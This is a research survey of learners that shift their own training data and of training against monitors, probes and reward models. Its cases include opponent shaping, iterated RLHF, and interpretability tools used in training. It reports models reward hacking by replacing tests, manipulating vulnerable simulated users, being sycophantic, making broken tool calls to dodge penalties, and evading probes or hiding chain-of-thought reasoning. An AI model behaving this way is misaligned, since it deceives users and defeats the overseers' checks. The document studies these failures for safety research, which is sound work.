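"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" studies changes that a learner's own outputs cause in the data it later receives. Such a shift can improve the learner's performance, which creates an incentive to cause it, but the incentive may be hidden from the learner. Even when training reveals the incentive, the learner may not act on it. A recommender, for instance, may be unable to work out which posts drive unpredictable users away. Good behaviour in a complicated environment is therefore weak evidence that an incentive is hidden. The paper's tests are simple enough that a learner should act on any incentive that training reveals.

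### A prediction that makes the next one easier

In the supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. Both average zero, so the learner is meant to predict zero for both. But whenever its prediction for y₂ exceeds 0.5, the next y₁ is exactly zero instead of having variance σ².

Suppose σ² and the variance of y₂ are both 1. Predicting zero for both y₁ and y₂ gives an average total squared error of 2 per step. Predicting just over 0.5 for y₂ adds 0.25 to the error on y₂ but removes the error on the next y₁, which lowers the total to 1.25. Ordinary gradient descent leaves this incentive out of the gradient because it treats the outcomes as fixed, as it did for the forecaster trained on recorded outcomes.

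Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners side by side. Every T steps, PBT ranks the learners by their latest performance, overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Random data make each learner's predictions drift. A learner whose predictions drift above 0.5 has a smaller error at the next step, so PBT is more likely to copy it. Learners trained without PBT passed the test, but those trained with PBT in a large population often failed.

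### A prisoner's dilemma against one's past self

The reinforcement-learning test has two actions, and the reward depends on the current action and the previous one:

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting adds 1/2 to the current reward and subtracts 1 from the next. A policy that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount to 0, so each update counts only the current reward. A learner passes if it defects, because defecting means it ignores its influence on later rewards.

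The test should be easy to pass with a score-function gradient. If the previous action was cooperation, it adds 1 to the current reward whichever action the policy samples now. As in decoupled approval, this contribution cancels on average, so the gradient reflects only the reward lost by cooperating. Learners trained this way did pass, but adding PBT often made them cooperate, especially with large populations and short intervals.

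One proposed cause is that the outer loop works on a longer timescale than the inner update. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with an outer loop that used a score-function gradient on the summed reward of the last T steps. The learners cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

However, PBT produced cooperation even at T = 1, when it ranked learners by a single reward. The other proposed cause is that a learner's policy is correlated with its situation. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, so its current reward is higher.

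Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that always cooperate until one switches to defecting. The defector earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so PBT copies it over another learner. At the next step the copy earns 1/2, but the original defector earns −1/2 because it also defected on the previous step. One step later both earn −1/2, and PBT starts to replace them with cooperators.

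Q-learning can exploit the same correlation without any outer loop. With the discount at 0 and a random action 10% of the time, it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. In a larger set of 30 runs that included these five, ten failed. Q-learning keeps an average reward for each action, but defecting after defecting earns −1/2, while cooperating after cooperating earns 0. Comparing the averages therefore partly compares the rewards for repeating each action. A similar problem spoiled decoupled Q-learning without its correction.

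These failures occurred only when Krueger and colleagues started the learner in the state that follows cooperation and gave it one invented memory of earning −1/2 by defecting. Otherwise, Q-learning always learned to defect. The PBT failures are stronger evidence because they occurred without such a memory.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which runs as many copies of the environment as there are learners and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that cooperates still loses 1/2, but the next learner in that copy gets the benefit of 1. PBT compares learners with each other, so cooperating now helps a competing learner.

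In both tests, swapping brought the unwanted behaviour down to nearly the level of training without PBT. It also prevented every Q-learning failure. The main exception was PBT with 10 learners and T = 1, where learners still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. With so few copies, a learner soon returns to one it has already influenced. In their work on path-specific objectives, Farquhar and colleagues point out that because of this reuse, swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

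### The recommender simulation

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step, a user visits, the recommender puts one article at the top, and the user clicks on something. Users of that type then become more or less likely to visit, depending on how much the top article interests them. Their interest in its topic always grows.

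The recommender is a small neural network trained to predict clicks. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 recommenders at a time, each with its own copy of the users, and compared training with and without population-based training (PBT). Every ten steps, PBT ranked the recommenders by accuracy and replaced the worst with copies of the best, without tuning any settings. Accuracy rose faster with PBT, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. Typically, one type of user made up nearly the whole audience after a few hundred steps.

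More accurate recommenders might cause more change even without an incentive, so Krueger and colleagues also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. PBT was associated with less change than ordinary training below 60% accuracy and more change above it. They suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can pick up the incentive. The result also required the simulation to start with a roughly even mix of users, and the makeup of the audience to change faster than users' interests.

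Context swapping didn't work here. The copies of the user population drift apart, so a recommender that moves between them faces users with different tastes. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the simulation, swapping at first slowed learning, which reduced the drift in users' interests. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and the interests ended up drifting more.

Farquhar and colleagues' own remedy changed the score that PBT used to rank recommenders. They scored each recommender by how well it would have done if users' interests had stayed at their starting values, had followed a simple rule, or had developed under random recommendations. All three versions reduced the drift in interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time. The mix of users changed as much as before. This was intended, because they consider it acceptable for a recommender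 to win loyalty with good service.

Interests still drifted, because in this simulation users come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender keeps showing users their favourite topic, which speeds up the drift whether or not the recommender has an incentive to cause it.

### Differentiating through another learner

The simulated users changed by a fixed rule. When a signal comes from another learner, the policy can influence that learner's next update. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, studied this in games between two learners. Let V₁ and V₂ be the players' expected returns, each depending on both players' parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. A naive learner treats its opponent as fixed:

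θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∂V₁/∂θ₁,

where δ is the step size. Their method, LOLA, assumes that the opponent is about to take a naive step of its own, η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂, and differentiates through that step. With one parameter per player, the update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ[∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η(∂V₁/∂θ₂)(∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)].

The last factor measures how a change in θ₁ would alter the opponent's step, and ∂V₁/∂θ₂ measures how much that step would help the first player. LOLA itself applies a stop-gradient to ∂V₁/∂θ₂, treating it as a constant, so the only gradient path it adds is the one through the opponent's learning.

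In the repeated prisoner's dilemma used to test LOLA, each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. A player who defects alone gets 0, and the other gets −3. Over 50 runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, which is almost constant defection, while pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06. LOLA learners played tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move, 81.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for naive learners. When a LOLA learner met a naive one, both did better than two naive learners, but the LOLA learner, which shaped its opponent, gained more (−1.28 versus −1.54).

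*COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA's assumption is wrong when its opponent is also a LOLA learner, and that LOLA can move players away from stable solutions. LOLA also needs the opponent's parameters or an estimate of them. In the Coin Game, where cooperating means collecting coins of one's own colour, estimating the parameters lowered the share of own-colour coins collected from about 80% to 60%.

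An outer loop can shape another learner without these derivatives. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) describes Model-Free Opponent Shaping, which treats a sequence of the opponent's learning steps as one long episode and needs no knowledge of the opponent's learning rule. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports training language-model agents to shape other learners in repeated games. A stop-gradient on the opponent's update would not block this shaping.

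### Retraining the reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers often collect new ratings on the policy's latest outputs, retrain the reward model and then train the policy again. The policy's outputs therefore influence the reward model's future parameters. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, treat the reward model much as LOLA treats an opponent. Let φ*(θ) be the parameters that the reward model reaches when it trains on the outputs of a policy with parameters θ. If J is the policy's objective, then

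dJ/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ)(dφ*/dθ).

Standard training uses only ∂J/∂θ and so acts like a naive learner. Gauthier and colleagues call the other term parameter steering and argue that leaving it out is harmful. To see why, suppose the reward model minimises squared error. In a simplified version of their method, the policy's reward for an output y becomes

r(y) − γ(r(y) − U(y))‖∇r(y)‖²,

where r(y) is the current score, U(y) is the output's true value, ∇r(y) is the slope of the score in the reward model's parameters, and γ sets the strength. The added term is proportional to how much the score of y would change if the reward model took one training step on y. For example, let γ‖∇r(y)‖² = 1. An output that scores 8 but deserves 5 then counts as 5, because the policy anticipates the correction.

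This argument for opening the gradient assumes that ratings reflect true value. If users rate a flattering answer 9 and the reward model currently gives it 5, replacing U(y) with their rating makes the answer count as 9. The term that discourages the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors would then encourage it to exploit the raters' mistakes.

In a ten-dimensional toy problem, Gauthier and colleagues found that standard training approached the best action and then drifted away, while training with the correction reached it. They also trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, using another language model in place of human raters. On 817 test questions, a judge preferred the corrected model's answers 440 times and the standard model's 256 times, with 121 ties. But this correction used the rater's preferences when choosing which outputs to reinforce, so some of the gain may come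 from that extra information. A version that estimated the correction from changes in the reward model won by only 242 to 201, with 374 ties.

Ordinary retraining can work better than this suggests. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small language models, using a fixed 7-billion-parameter model as the rater. In the first round, policies that moved far from their starting point had true scores below zero. By the fourth, the true score stayed positive at that distance, though a small gap remained between the reward model's scores and the true ones. The best results came from keeping all earlier ratings and restarting the policy from its original parameters each round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early reward hacking.

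The two results probably differ because the reward models differed in how much they could learn and remember. Gauthier and colleagues' toy reward model trained on only the 50 most recent outputs, and the failure was most likely when the model was too small to represent the true values. In both studies, though, the rater was fixed, so neither tested a policy that could change the people rating it.

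### Ratings from users the policy has influenced

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, came closer to testing this. They repeatedly retrained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, without a separate reward model. In one setting, a user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then acts on the advice and continues the conversation. Williams and colleagues programmed users to have a good experience if they took the harmful action, which could raise their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the risks and made users much more likely to take the action.

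They call this setting unrealistic, but they also found that in simulated therapy conversations, the model learned to manipulate vulnerable users even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, and it treated the others normally. Mixing in safety training or using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to influence a rater within a conversation. But the simulated users started each conversation afresh, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when users carry the effects of one model into their ratings of the next.

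Real users' reactions can also reward behaviour that nobody intended. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model at Meta to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart emoji. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter policy on the reward model's score and on scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline. When hearts had too much weight, the policy learned to end messages with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often leave a heart when they close a conversation, so this may exploit an existing habit rather than change anyone's preferences.

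### Tuning, releases and continual retraining

Ordinary tuning is less powerful than PBT because it usually compares settings and trains each model from fresh parameters. It can reveal a hidden incentive only if some setting affects whether the learner responds to that incentive. In the prisoner's dilemma test, the discount factor is such a setting. Cooperating lowers reward by 1/2 now and raises it by 1 at the next step, so it is worthwhile for any discount factor above 1/2. A search that included the discount factor and ranked policies by average reward would choose a value above 1/2. This follows from the reward table, but Krueger and colleagues did not test such a search, and whether tuning has this effect on large language models is still conjecture.

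Choosing which model to release is also an outer loop, and it went wrong in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it after it did well in A/B tests, which compare versions on real users. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. The Decoder, summarising reporting by the New York Times, adds that one version won the A/B tests because users came back more often.

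A release decision based on return rates can reward effects that appear only after a conversation ends, including changes in the user. An inner update that scores single responses would miss those effects. The GPT-4o case doesn't establish that this happened, because the new reward alone could have caused the sycophancy and OpenAI published no comparison that separates the two causes. The case does show that choosing by user metrics didn't filter out the sycophancy.

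Han and colleagues suggest using their heart-predicting reward model, alongside other checks, to help decide whether to release a model. Across ten models, its scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts. But none of the ten had trained directly on those scores, and a policy trained on them could also exploit the reward model's errors when it was being considered for release.

Some developers now continually retrain their models on interactions with real users. In 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, described a system that turns these interactions into rewards and produces a new version of its model about every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, users kept the model's edits 2.28% more often, but the model also learned to make broken tool calls to avoid negative rewards and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Both behaviors change which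 actions receive a score, so policies can learn to influence which training data is collected during ordinary use.

Continual retraining may also favour models that change their users' standards, but this is still conjecture. Testing it would require following the same people through several rounds of retraining. One group could rate successive versions of a model trained on its own ratings, while another group rated versions trained on other people's ratings. This would be context swapping with real users, and if the groups' preferences drifted apart, it would face the same difficulty as in the recommender simulation.

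## Monitors and activation probes in the training signal

A reward model only has to guide training, but developers often also rely on a monitor after training to check whether the policy behaves badly. Training the policy on the monitor's verdicts can ruin that check, even when the training improves behaviour. The danger depends largely on how much of the monitor's output reaches the policy's parameters.

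### Five uses of a monitor

Let x be a text that the policy writes, and let h(x; θ) be the policy's internal activations as it processes that text. A probe turns these activations into a score, such as the probability that the text is deceptive. Another kind of monitor, a judge, is a separate language model that reads only the text. The table lists uses of monitors by how much information about the monitor they give to training, from most to least.

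| Use | What reaches the policy's parameters |
|---|---|
| Differentiating through a probe | The slope of the score in every activation the probe reads |
| Reward penalty | The score or verdict on each sampled text, as a number |
| Preference labels | Which of two texts the monitor rated better |
| Screening | Only the texts that the monitor did not flag |
| Evaluation only | Nothing |

A monitor can also decide which parameters an example updates, as in gradient routing. Evaluation belongs at the bottom of the table only if nobody uses the results to choose between policies. A developer who trains ten policies and keeps the one with the fewest flags is optimizing against the monitor in an outer loop.

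An example shows how a penalty differs from screening. GRPO, a common score-function method for language models, samples several answers to a prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Suppose it samples four answers, of which a correct one and a hack each earn 3 and two wrong ones each earn 0. The table shows the resulting differences, without GRPO's further rescaling.

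| Answer | No monitor | Penalty of 3 | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.5 | +2.25 | +2 |
| Hack, flagged | +1.5 | −0.75 | No update |
| Wrong (each) | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1 |

A penalty makes the flagged hack less likely, whereas screening only stops training from reinforcing it. A hack that the monitor misses gets +1.5 in all three columns, so both methods favour such hacks.

### Reading a frozen copy

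A probe can read activations from the policy being trained, which gives the score f(h(x; θ)), or from a frozen copy of the original model, which gives f(h(x; θ₀)). Either score can fall because the policy writes a different text x. The first score can also fall because the policy represents the same text differently. This can't happen with the frozen copy, because θ affects its score only through x.

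As with any frozen reward model, the policy can still find texts that the probe misjudges. A frozen copy also shows only how the original model represents a text, not what the trained policy was computing when it wrote it. If the policy learns a kind of deception that the original model doesn't recognise, the probe can't detect it.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used frozen-copy probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model, to correct its own false claims:

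1. The policy writes a long factual answer. One probe locates the claims in it, and another estimates whether each claim is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the program asks the policy in a separate context to keep, retract or correct it.
3. A probe for retractions or a probe for corrections scores the reply by reading a frozen copy of the original model.
4. The program multiplies that score by ratings for legibility and relevance, and the product is the reward.

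Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, labelled the probes' training examples. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using it as the reward for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000. The probes cost about $3,800.

The finished system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but only 10 of those 58 points came from changes to the policy's answers without corrections. Another 35 came from leaving corrections in the text, which made the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The number of claims per answer stayed at about 63, so the reduction did not come from making fewer claims.

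Prasad and colleagues found that their reward probes also still worked on the trained policy. When used to choose the best of 32 corrections, the probes did as well on the trained policy's activations as on the frozen copy's, although this test used only one training run. The researchers conclude that learning the task was easier for the policy than evading the probe, and they warn that further optimisation might change this. None of the runs in their main experiments applied the reward probes to the live policy, so it is unclear how much of the success is due to the frozen copy.

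Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, applied the design to a model that writes practice problems for another model, the solver. Their probe predicts whether a problem has the right difficulty, which for code means the solver succeeds in one to three of eight attempts. Training raised the share of such coding problems from 10.1% to 20.0% for a 3-billion-parameter solver, as measured by running the solver. But the problems converged on a single topic, much as Clark and colleagues' image generators converged on one picture. Rewarding each problem by the lowest score from several probes reduced the convergence and still raised the share of suitable problems by 86%.

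Wolf and colleagues also found that a probe's accuracy poorly predicts how useful it is as a reward. A probe can classify stored examples well but give nearly the same score to everything the current policy writes, which provides almost no training signal. They therefore measured how much the reward varied across the original model's outputs before choosing a probe.

### The same probes as labels and as a loss

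*Features as Rewards* used the probe's output as a numerical reward. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) compared two other methods, using a probe to generate preference labels and differentiating through the probe, on Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training.

For the preference version, the original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A probe scored the replies, and the least and most toxic became a pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then raised the probability of the less toxic reply relative to the more toxic one. In the baseline, a text classifier chose the pairs instead. The supervised version was meant to let the model learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic. The model learned to predict 10,000 toxic comments while the loss included the probe's score, and the gradient ran through the probe into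 the model.

The table shows the share of toxic replies after training and the accuracy of two kinds of probe that training never used. The original model's share of toxic replies was 22–23%. Held-out probes were made before training, and retrained probes learned from the finished model's activations. Accuracy here is the chance that a probe scores a random toxic example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

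| Training | Toxic replies | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, one probe | 14% | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15% | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training favors keeping the features the probe reads, because those features separate good replies from bad ones. A simpler explanation for why the labelling probes stayed accurate is that they scored the original model's replies before training began, so later changes in activations could not alter the labels.

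In the supervised version, by contrast, the training text was fixed, so training could lower the probe's score only by changing the activations for that text. This may be why the penalty accomplished so little. In a separate test with ten probes used in turn, Wehner and Fritz varied the penalty's strength from 1 to 1,000, and toxicity stayed between 32% and 37%.

These results come from one training run per method and 100 test prompts, so the difference between 38% and 35% is three replies. The high accuracy of the retrained probes in the supervised runs is more informative, because it means a new probe could still detect toxicity in the activations after training with the penalty.

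### Random errors and real ones

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a policy that could gain by getting past a monitor. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems without chain of thought, and repeated each setting with ten random seeds. An answer earned a reward of 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for being valid code. A flaw in the environment let the model replace the tests with its own, and without a monitor, the model learned to exploit this flaw in all ten runs.

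They then subtracted 3 from the reward of every answer that a monitor flagged. One monitor was a probe on the live policy, trained on general examples of deception, with no gradient passing through it. Another was the much larger Qwen3 235B, used as a judge. With either monitor, most runs still ended in reward hacking.

To find out why, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. On sample answers collected before training, the judge was right 86% of the time and the probe 76%.

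The reward arithmetic helps to explain this. With a monitor that is right 90% of the time whatever the answer, a hack earns on average

3 + 0.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8.

An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time when hacking emerges, and the monitor wrongly flags 10% of attempts, so it earns

0.35 × 3 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25.

Honesty gets more reward, but at 70% accuracy the same calculation gives 1.4 for hacking and 0.65 for honesty. Random errors alone therefore don't remove the incentive to hack, but they do stop the policy from improving its odds by switching to another kind of hack, because every kind escapes equally often. A real monitor's errors follow a pattern, and if the policy moves towards hacks that the monitor always misses, each one gets the full 3.5.

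A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor predictor of how well it will hold up. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 were almost equally accurate as judges before training (86% and 85%), but policies trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B and hurt GLM 5.1.

Patterned errors can also help the designer. *Steering RL Training* (2025), an earlier benchmark by the same researchers, used three seeds and shorter training. A probe trained on hacks from the same programming task was only 80% accurate during training, but using it as a penalty prevented hacking in all three runs. A simulated monitor with 90% accuracy failed in one. The probe may have reacted to early steps towards hacking that the true labels did not count as hacking.

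### Suppressing hacks without teaching evasion

Wong and colleagues measured how much a monitor dominates the reward by dividing the average penalty by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. The more the monitor dominated, the fewer runs hacked (a correlation of −0.65). When penalties were weak or rare, the policy hacked and accepted the penalty, with no need to evade the monitor.

Strong penalties could also make evading the monitor the easiest way to raise the reward. With probes, the policy's activations shifted further as the monitor's share of the reward grew, though this correlation was weaker (0.24 in absolute value). The most extreme penalty was graded and worth up to twice the reward for a correct answer. It penalized almost every answer to some degree, and 40% of the runs that used it collapsed into useless answers that scored low on the probe.

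Screening avoided the shift in activations entirely but did not reliably stop the hacking, because hacks that the probe missed from the start still received reward. Even screening with the true labels failed in four of ten runs. It removed every successful hack but kept answers that attempted the hack without meeting its strict definition, and training reinforced those attempts. A penalty on the successful hacks would have discouraged all the related behaviour, including the attempts, as the −0.75 in the small example does.

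Training on easier problems reduced hacking both with and without monitors. When the untrained model's success rate on the problems was 49% instead of 20%, only 60% of unmonitored runs learned to hack. This is consistent with the reward arithmetic, since a higher success rate raises the expected reward of an honest attempt but not of a hack.

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons together in two further tasks, using easier problems and monitors that flagged more answers. They paired probes with screening, and stronger judges with penalties. In a medical chat task, where the hack was agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, both kinds of monitor reduced hacking to the level seen in training without the loophole. In a biography task, where the hack was inventing facts, the judge eliminated the hacking, but the probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged and barely helped.

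### Whether a plain penalty changes the activations

Representation drift is the probe's score on the trained policy's activations minus its score on the original model's activations for the same text. Holding the text fixed separates a change in how the policy represents its answers from a change in what it writes. Negative drift means the probe has become less sensitive to the policy.

Researchers disagree about when drift occurs. According to Wong and colleagues, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) found drift when training differentiated through the probe, but not when the probe only supplied a reward penalty. Wong and colleagues found drift with penalties alone. The average drift was −0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.37 to −0.12. The policy first learned hacks that the probe already misjudged, and its activations shifted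 only after hacking had become common.

This result is surprising because drift measures how much the probe's score falls on the same text, and a score-function update, which treats the score as a constant, does not reward such a fall. A possible explanation is that the same parameters choose the words and produce the activations. Reinforcing texts that happened to get low scores may therefore also strengthen the internal states behind those scores, which then appear with other texts. If so, a stop-gradient on the probe removes the direct pressure on the activations but leaves this indirect effect.

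Differences in set-up might explain the disagreement. Wong and colleagues say that some earlier experiments, including those of Taufeeque and colleagues, needed prompting, extra fine-tuning or length penalties to make a model hack, and that many studies ran their probes on a frozen copy of the model. Their own evidence comes from one small model, but drift appeared in several settings, including some where it could not have been a by-product of hacking.

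In one such run, a very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of answers at the start. The policy never hacked, so every flag was a false alarm. By the end, the flags had almost disappeared and drift had reached −0.2. Wong and colleagues then tested the probe on stored hacks from other runs and found that it caught 89% of them before this training but only 48% afterwards. Nothing in the outputs looked wrong. Fewer flags are therefore weak evidence that a policy is improving, and a developer who trains on a live probe needs to run the original model on the same texts to measure drift directly.

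### Penalties and the chain of thought

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final output. Developers can monitor this reasoning, but Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) found that penalising what a monitor sees there can make the reasoning less revealing without stopping the behaviour the penalty targets. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) found that the reasoning can become less revealing even when the monitor sees only the output. Their remedies limit which tokens (the small pieces of text a model writes one at a time), or which model, a penalty updates.

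The score-function gradient shows how a penalty can reach reasoning that the monitor never reads. Let c be the chain of thought, y the output and m(y) the monitor's verdict on the output. The probability of the whole text is π(c)π(y | c), so a penalty of strength λ contributes

−λm(y)[∇log π(c) + ∇log π(y | c)].

The term with log π(c) makes any reasoning that came before a flagged output less likely. Suppose, for example, that the reasoning mentions cheating half the time. The monitor flags 80% of the outputs that follow such reasoning and 20% of the others. With a penalty of 1, the average update to the logit for mentioning cheating is

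0.5 × (−0.8) × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.2) × (−0.5) = −0.15.

The policy learns to mention cheating less. That is good if it also plans to cheat less, but the update doesn't distinguish a policy that has dropped the plan from one that no longer writes it down.

A token-level limit removes the log π(c) term from the penalty but keeps it for the task reward. In the example, the −0.15 becomes zero. MONA similarly stops later rewards from reinforcing earlier actions. The drawback is that the penalty no longer discourages reasoning that leads to bad outputs. It can only train the policy to write a better output after the same reasoning.

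Even without the log π(c) term, training a model to produce harmless-looking outputs may change its reasoning, because the same parameters generate both the reasoning c and the output y. Using separate models for the reasoning and the output prevents this, since the penalty can then update the output model alone.

### For and against training on interpretability tools

Critics call training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". They argue mainly that a developer who trains against bad behaviour can still look for its causes in the chain of thought, and then in the activations, but has nothing further to check if training has already used the activations. A commenter on Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) adds that AI companies tend to adopt a useful method unless someone has shown that it hides bad behaviour, so a method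 that seems to fix reward hacking may spread before anyone has a detector they can trust.

Nanda replies that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and that only experiments can show whether activations are a worse proxy than outputs. Activations might be better for some purposes, such as training a model to act well for the right reasons rather than because it is being watched. Nanda also expects gradient descent to take the easiest path. If a model can score well only by evading the probe, the probe has to be extremely robust. If good behaviour also scores well, evading the probe only has to be harder than learning the good behaviour. The results of Prasad and colleagues fit this, as does the effect of easier problems on Qwen3-4B.

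In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Goodfire, the company behind *Features as Rewards*, argues for using interpretability in training. It concedes that simply backpropagating through a probe teaches a model to fool the probe, and it favours using frozen copies of the model and methods that select what the model learns from each example. A commenter in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* objects that such selection moves the pressure to parts of the model nobody understands. Two of Goodfire's leaders, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, called the techniques immature on The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* and agreed that developers probably shouldn't use them on frontier models yet.

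Goodfire also proposes training with some interpretability tools and testing with others. The evidence on whether this works is mixed. When Wong and colleagues trained policies against one judge, its accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34%. A second judge of the same general kind is therefore a poor test of a policy trained against the first. Probes looked more independent, since drift was concentrated at the monitored layer and one nearby, and probes at more distant layers did not lose sensitivity.

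Another possible safeguard is to retrain the probe after the policy has finished training, which worked for Wehner and Fritz. Nanda thinks this will often work if the probe used during training stayed frozen, but warns against repeatedly retraining the probe while the policy learns, because this rewards activations that no probe can read. One commenter doubts that each new round is riskier than the last, but Nanda replies that the pressure accumulates.

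Fitting a new probe also requires labelled examples of the bad behaviour from the finished policy. Wehner and Fritz could get them from a text classifier, and Wong and colleagues could get them by running the real tests. A developer has no such labels for deception that leaves no trace in the output, which is where a working probe would be most useful.

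## Gradient routing: letting a monitor decide which parameters learn

In gradient routing, a developer uses a monitor's flags only to determine which parameters the flagged examples can update. Those examples keep their ordinary reward or loss, so the developer can use the monitor in training without penalising or discarding any example.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the method. Let a be the output of some part of a network and m a mask that the designer chooses for each example. The program replaces a with

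m·a + (1 − m)·sg(a).

The value is always a. When m = 1, the gradient flows as usual, and when m = 0, the stop-gradient blocks it. Gradient routing is therefore a stop-gradient that the designer can switch on or off for each example and each part of the network.

In the talk *Gradient Routing*, Turner (2024) explains why a designer might prefer routing to a penalty. Penalising a capability can leave it in place and train the model not to show it. With routing, the model may learn the capability, but only in parameters the designer can later delete.

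### Expand, route, ablate

Cloud and colleagues first used routing to make a small language model forget a topic. They trained it on children's stories, of which a fifth mentioned trees, forests or woodland, and wanted it to be bad at those and good at the rest. The procedure had three steps:

1. Expand: add 64 neurons to each of five layers.
2. Route: train on all the stories, but on words typical of the tree stories, mask the gradient to the original neurons in those layers.
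3. Ablate: delete the added neurons, then train briefly on 64 other stories to repair the damage.

When every tree story was labeled, a developer could simply filter them out of the training data, and this was harder to undo by retraining than routing was. Routing removed more of the model's ability to predict tree stories than filtering did when some of those stories were unlabeled, although the model also became worse at the other stories.

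Cloud and colleagues call their explanation absorption. Once the added neurons have learned about trees, they also help to predict the unlabelled tree stories. This leaves fewer errors for training to correct, so the original neurons learn less about the topic. In another experiment, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a model's activations. The words most closely aligned with that dimension then included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", although Cloud and colleagues had not routed those words.

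Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured how much knowledge remains after deletion. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English and Spanish stories, routing Spanish to a small set of parameters but leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted those parameters, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By that measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the remaining parameters. But they chose the unlabelled text at random, whereas a real monitor tends to miss particular kinds of behaviour.

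### The gridworld test

Cloud and colleagues also tried routing in reinforcement learning, on a five-by-five grid with a diamond and a ghost. The designer wants the policy to reach the diamond but can see which square it reached only when that square is under oversight. The policy can see which squares are under oversight, so it can behave differently when nobody is checking.

The policy contains two small networks, called experts, and a gate that mixes their outputs. Reaching the diamond square earns the same reward as reaching the ghost square. When the designer can see that the policy reached the diamond, the update changes only the diamond expert. When the designer can see that it reached the ghost, the update changes only the ghost expert. Other episodes update both. After training, the designer sets the gate to use only the diamond expert.

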